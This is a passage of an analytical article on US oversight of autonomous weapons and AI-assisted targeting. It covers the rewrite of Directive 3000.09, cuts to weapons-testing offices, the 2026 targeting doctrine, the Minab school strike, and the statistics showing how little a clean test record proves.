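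For a system that learns during use, engineers could freeze the software in the field and send out updates only after testing. This would delay corrections, but the directive requires weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly when they behave in unintended ways. A faulty target category might need a fix the same day, while proper testing could take weeks. Engineers could switch off that category in the meantime, if the weapon allows it.

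### Looser rules and fewer testers

In a speech to senior officers in September 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that US forces "don't fight with stupid rules of engagement". He wanted fewer restrictions, more authority for soldiers and more lethality. Earlier that year, he had confirmed a report that the United States had widened the range of people its forces could target.

General McChrystal changed how soldiers behaved in Afghanistan partly by repeating what he wanted. Hegseth's speech could likewise encourage soldiers to shoot sooner even if nobody rewrote their rules-of-engagement cards, but a hand-coded threshold would stay at 90 per cent until somebody edited it. However, a system later trained on what soldiers did after the speech could learn the looser practice without any new written order.

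Hegseth also cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees weapons tests under realistic conditions. In a May 2025 memo, he reduced it to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, because he considered some of its work redundant. Under the directive, the office's jobs include setting test standards for autonomous weapons and deciding what data to collect after they are fielded. That year the Pentagon also moved to close offices it had set up to reduce civilian harm.

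A report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, gives some reason to doubt that oversight is keeping up, although fewer staff could still do good work if they dropped only duplicate tasks. The GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after fielding, as the department's responsible AI guidelines encourage. The division that helps teach these guidelines had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026.

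The survey covered only ten projects, and some were at an early stage. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines, and the survey does not show that any weapon behaved badly. But monitoring matters most for changes that a new senior review might not cover, such as a higher casualty limit.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on joint targeting, which explains how US forces choose what to attack. The document is unclassified but not public, so outsiders know it mainly from Bloomberg's report. A new chapter describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current practice a person initiates them. The speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI, according to the chapter, "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

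Other passages of the doctrine are more cautious, recognising serious moral and legal dilemmas in relying exclusively on AI. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. It includes new material on civilian harm and holds commanders responsible for following the law and the ROE whatever automated tool they use. A chapter about a possible future does not authorise a particular weapon, and Directive 3000.09 still applied.

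A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from a multiyear process that drew on exercises, war games and an assessment of future threats. Another Pentagon official said that a human was "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI did not autonomously select or strike targets. The second statement describes current practice, so it does not contradict a chapter on the future. It is also consistent with using software that recommends targets to an officer, as in Gaza.

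Much of that software may fall outside the directive, which applies only to weapon systems. The House Armed Services Committee wanted to use the 2027 defence bill to extend it to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Lawmakers were concerned about AI that generates target lists, as well as about weapons that fire.

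### The order to rewrite the directive

Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, and to review it every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. The 90 days ended on 3 September. The revision could change any of the 2023 requirements described here. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

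The memorandum justifies the faster pace by arguing that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" while competitors kept developing autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. In the memorandum, robustness includes performing well outside the conditions a system was built for, a demanding standard if testers apply it strictly. Officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, and the plans include an AI test range if Congress funds it.

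A yearly review could keep the policy from falling behind the technology. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that policy was probably lagging. She spoke at a hearing where senators discussed a proposal to raise the budget of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion, a roughly 244-fold increase in one year (Army Times, 2026). Any testing organisation would find it hard to grow that fast.

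The main objection to the 90-day deadline was about safety. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat, asked Hegseth how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing friendly fire. He warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger accidents in hastily fielded systems, and that allies might respond by restricting US access to bases. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that he was pressing for specific measures. The deadline applied to writing the policy, not to testing weapons, so a quick rewrite could in principle have produced stricter tests.

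An expert quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026) pointed out that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress. This makes the directive easier to update for new technology, but also easier to weaken.

The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable or materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps testers, because a supplier could otherwise change a model after they had approved it. But it also prevents a supplier from stopping a use it considers unsafe unless the government agrees.

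A separate dispute concerned the limits that suppliers place on the use of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon ordered a policy requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. It argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company. Under the Pentagon's position, the government sets any restrictions beyond the law through policy and ROE, which makes the Pentagon's own reviews more important.

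### Ten days for a legal review

On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of weapons and sensors that defend against drones. Legal reviews of these weapons should generally take no more than 10 days once lawyers have the information they need. ExecutiveGov reports that the armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. If testing suggests the risk is low or manageable, officials will issue interim approvals while the longer paperwork continues.

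Hegseth gave his reason in a corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November: "Protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions". Unauthorised drones had repeatedly flown over US bases. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Under the correction, completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's lawyers through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force.

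Ten days may be plenty of time for lawyers to review a device that jams a drone's radio link, especially if they have already approved a similar one. A gun that shoots drones down over a town raises more questions, because its bullets and the wreckage could hit people below. The time limit starts only when the lawyers have the necessary information, so it does not force testers to finish in 10 days. Whoever decides that the information is complete therefore determines when the 10 days begin.

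An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. This may expose weak excuses for delay, but it also makes refusing more work than approving. Ukraine's records had the opposite gap, because units documented their strikes but rarely their decisions not to fire. Reviewers could learn most from a system that recorded the reasons both for proceeding and for declining.

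The memo changed approval and testing, unlike Hegseth's statements on ROE. It did not loosen the rules on when forces may fire at a drone. The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says that existing procedures for using counter-drone systems still apply and that the memo does not authorise breaking the law or compromising public safety.

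### The school in Minab

During the 2026 war with Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It killed an estimated 120 children, according to the Bloomberg report. The Pentagon announced an investigation a few weeks before it approved the new targeting doctrine, but nobody has shown that the doctrine reflects lessons from the strike.

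AI's role in the strike is much less clear. The US military had AI tools on its classified networks, including Anthropic's, and they were available for operations in Iran. This does not show that software put the school on a target list, or that an officer relied on software in approving the strike. The Pentagon's statement that its AI does not select targets autonomously does not rule out AI involvement, because software can recommend a target that a person then approves.

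Investigators would need to distinguish several possible causes. An old record might have shown the school as part of the base, software might have mislabeled an accurate image, or the weapon might have missed a lawful target. Commanders might also have known about the school and misjudged the danger. Better AI might reduce labeling errors, but a more accurate classifier could repeat the mistake if it relied on the same outdated record.

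Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation might catch such errors. Software could compare each proposed target with public maps and flag anything unexpected for a person to examine. If it flagged 5 per cent of 1,000 targets and each check took half an hour, analysts would need only 25 hours. The method would miss any building that the public maps also got wrong, and it would work only if commanders waited for the results.

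Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions supported by AI. The same concern applies to the 20-second checks in Gaza that an officer described. This concern is a good reason to record how long each approval takes, but it is not evidence about what happened in Minab.

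### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that testers run a weapon through n trials and it never breaks a rule. If its true chance of a violation in each trial is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, testers set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the 95 per cent upper bound is 3/3,000, or one violation in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 trials are too few to establish that. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean trials.

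A few violations raise the bound, though less than people might expect:

| Violations in 3,000 trials | 95% upper bound | Violations this would allow in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.6 in 1,000 | 16 |
| 2 | 2.1 in 1,000 | 21 |

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If testers run 60 scenarios 50 times each, and the weapon always responds the same way to a given scenario, they have 60 independent trials rather than 3,000. The bound is then about 5 per cent. By the same reasoning, even a language model with a perfect score on WARBENCH's 136 scenarios could have a violation rate of about 2 per cent.

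An overall figure can also be misleading about a rare category. If ambulances appear in only 30 of the 3,000 trials and the weapon attacks none of them, the result is still consistent with a weapon that would attack almost one ambulance in ten. Testers can solve this by including many more ambulances than the weapon would normally encounter and reporting those results separately.

When engineers test many versions of a weapon, one that breaks its rules too often can pass by chance. A version with a true rate of one violation in 1,000 trials has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without one. If engineers test 20 versions with that rate, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Testers should therefore record the versions that failed and run the chosen one through new trials.

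These numbers matter for the Pentagon's plan to judge autonomous systems by results. In an October 2026 letter about Project Agincourt, which aims to speed up adoption of these systems, two officials wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which ones to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. An exercise can expose problems that a simulator leaves out. But if a weapon makes 50 attacks in an exercise without a violation, the upper bound on its violation rate is still about 6 per cent.

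Combat provides more realistic evidence, but it means testing on real people. The results are also harder to score, because the army may never find out whom a strike killed. If investigators discover only half of all violations, a record with no known violations gives an upper bound on the violation rate of 6/n instead of 3/n. An army that records everyone it kills as a fighter could continue indefinitely without discovering a violation.

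### Why a new rule or theatre voids the figure

The bound applies to one version of the weapon, one definition of a violation and one mix of situations. Suppose that 1 per cent of the test situations are doubtful, such as when a man might be carrying either a tool or a rifle, and that the weapon breaks the rules in 5 per cent of these and never in the rest. Its overall violation rate is 0.5 in 1,000, so it has a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a violation.

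The army then sends the weapon to a city where 30 per cent of situations are doubtful. There it breaks the rules in 15 of every 1,000 situations, 15 times the upper bound from the tests. The rate is higher because the testers measured the weapon in a place where few situations were doubtful. Their arithmetic was correct, and the software has not changed since.

A change in the ROE has a similar effect. Suppose the weapon held fire in 400 of the 3,000 trials because its estimate of civilian deaths exceeded the limit of one. If a commander raises the limit to 10, it may attack in all 400. The old results show that the weapon could hold fire in those cases, but not whom it would hit if it attacked. Testers would need about 3,000 clean trials of the newly permitted attacks to reach a bound of one in 1,000.

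Testers may not have to discard the other 2,600 results. If the old and new rules lead to the same action in those cases, the results still describe what the weapon does. A stricter rule can be easier to assess, because testers can search the old records for attacks that it would have forbidden. Reusing old results works best when the limit is a separate, readable condition. If engineers have retrained the whole policy for the new order, the weapon's behaviour may have changed in any of the 3,000 cases.

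An army could therefore test the parts separately, measuring how often the classifier makes mistakes in a particular place and checking that a filter applies each casualty limit correctly. A formal proof can verify the filter for every input its model allows. Testers would still need to test the complete weapon, because an estimate of civilian deaths that is good enough for a limit of zero may be badly wrong for a crowded building.

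The counter-drone memo partly accounts for this. It lets officials reuse results for the same system, configuration and use, and requires another safety review if a material change creates a new risk. It leaves officials to judge whether a new theatre counts as a material change, and encourages them to decide quickly.

### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical difficulty

Counting violations doesn't account for how hard each trial was. In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV). It aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. The programme does not build weapons. Its contractors use simulated scenarios that they can vary, for example by adding civilians or making a target harder to identify.

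Such a benchmark could help when a weapon moves to a new theatre. If testers know that the weapon does well on easy missions and badly on hard ones, a commander can compare his own mission with both, which a single average score would not let him do. The benchmark could also show whether a new order has changed the weapon's task from an easy one to a hard one, even though its code is the same.

The method relies on people to judge what makes one mission harder than another. Two experts may agree that a street market is harder than an empty desert but disagree about a funeral attended by fighters. Combining such judgements into one number might make the score look more objective than it is. The related scheme that Arkin, Wagner and colleagues proposed has the same problem. Scoring a few real systems and showing where the experts disagreed would test the idea better than another description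 of the method.

### Limits in the treaty talks

Governments have also discussed controls on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 its expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets a system can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and that they should train its operators. The group then received a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Its later drafts referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Like the American phrase, this leaves people to decide how much control is appropriate in each case.

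Limits on area and time are the easiest for software to check, and they would also make test results more useful. A weapon allowed to operate for two hours in one stretch of desert is more likely to encounter conditions like those in its trials than one allowed to search a whole country for a month. A limit on target types depends on the classifier correctly identifying targets, and "military vehicles" is a much safer category in that desert than in a city where both sides drive the same pickup trucks.
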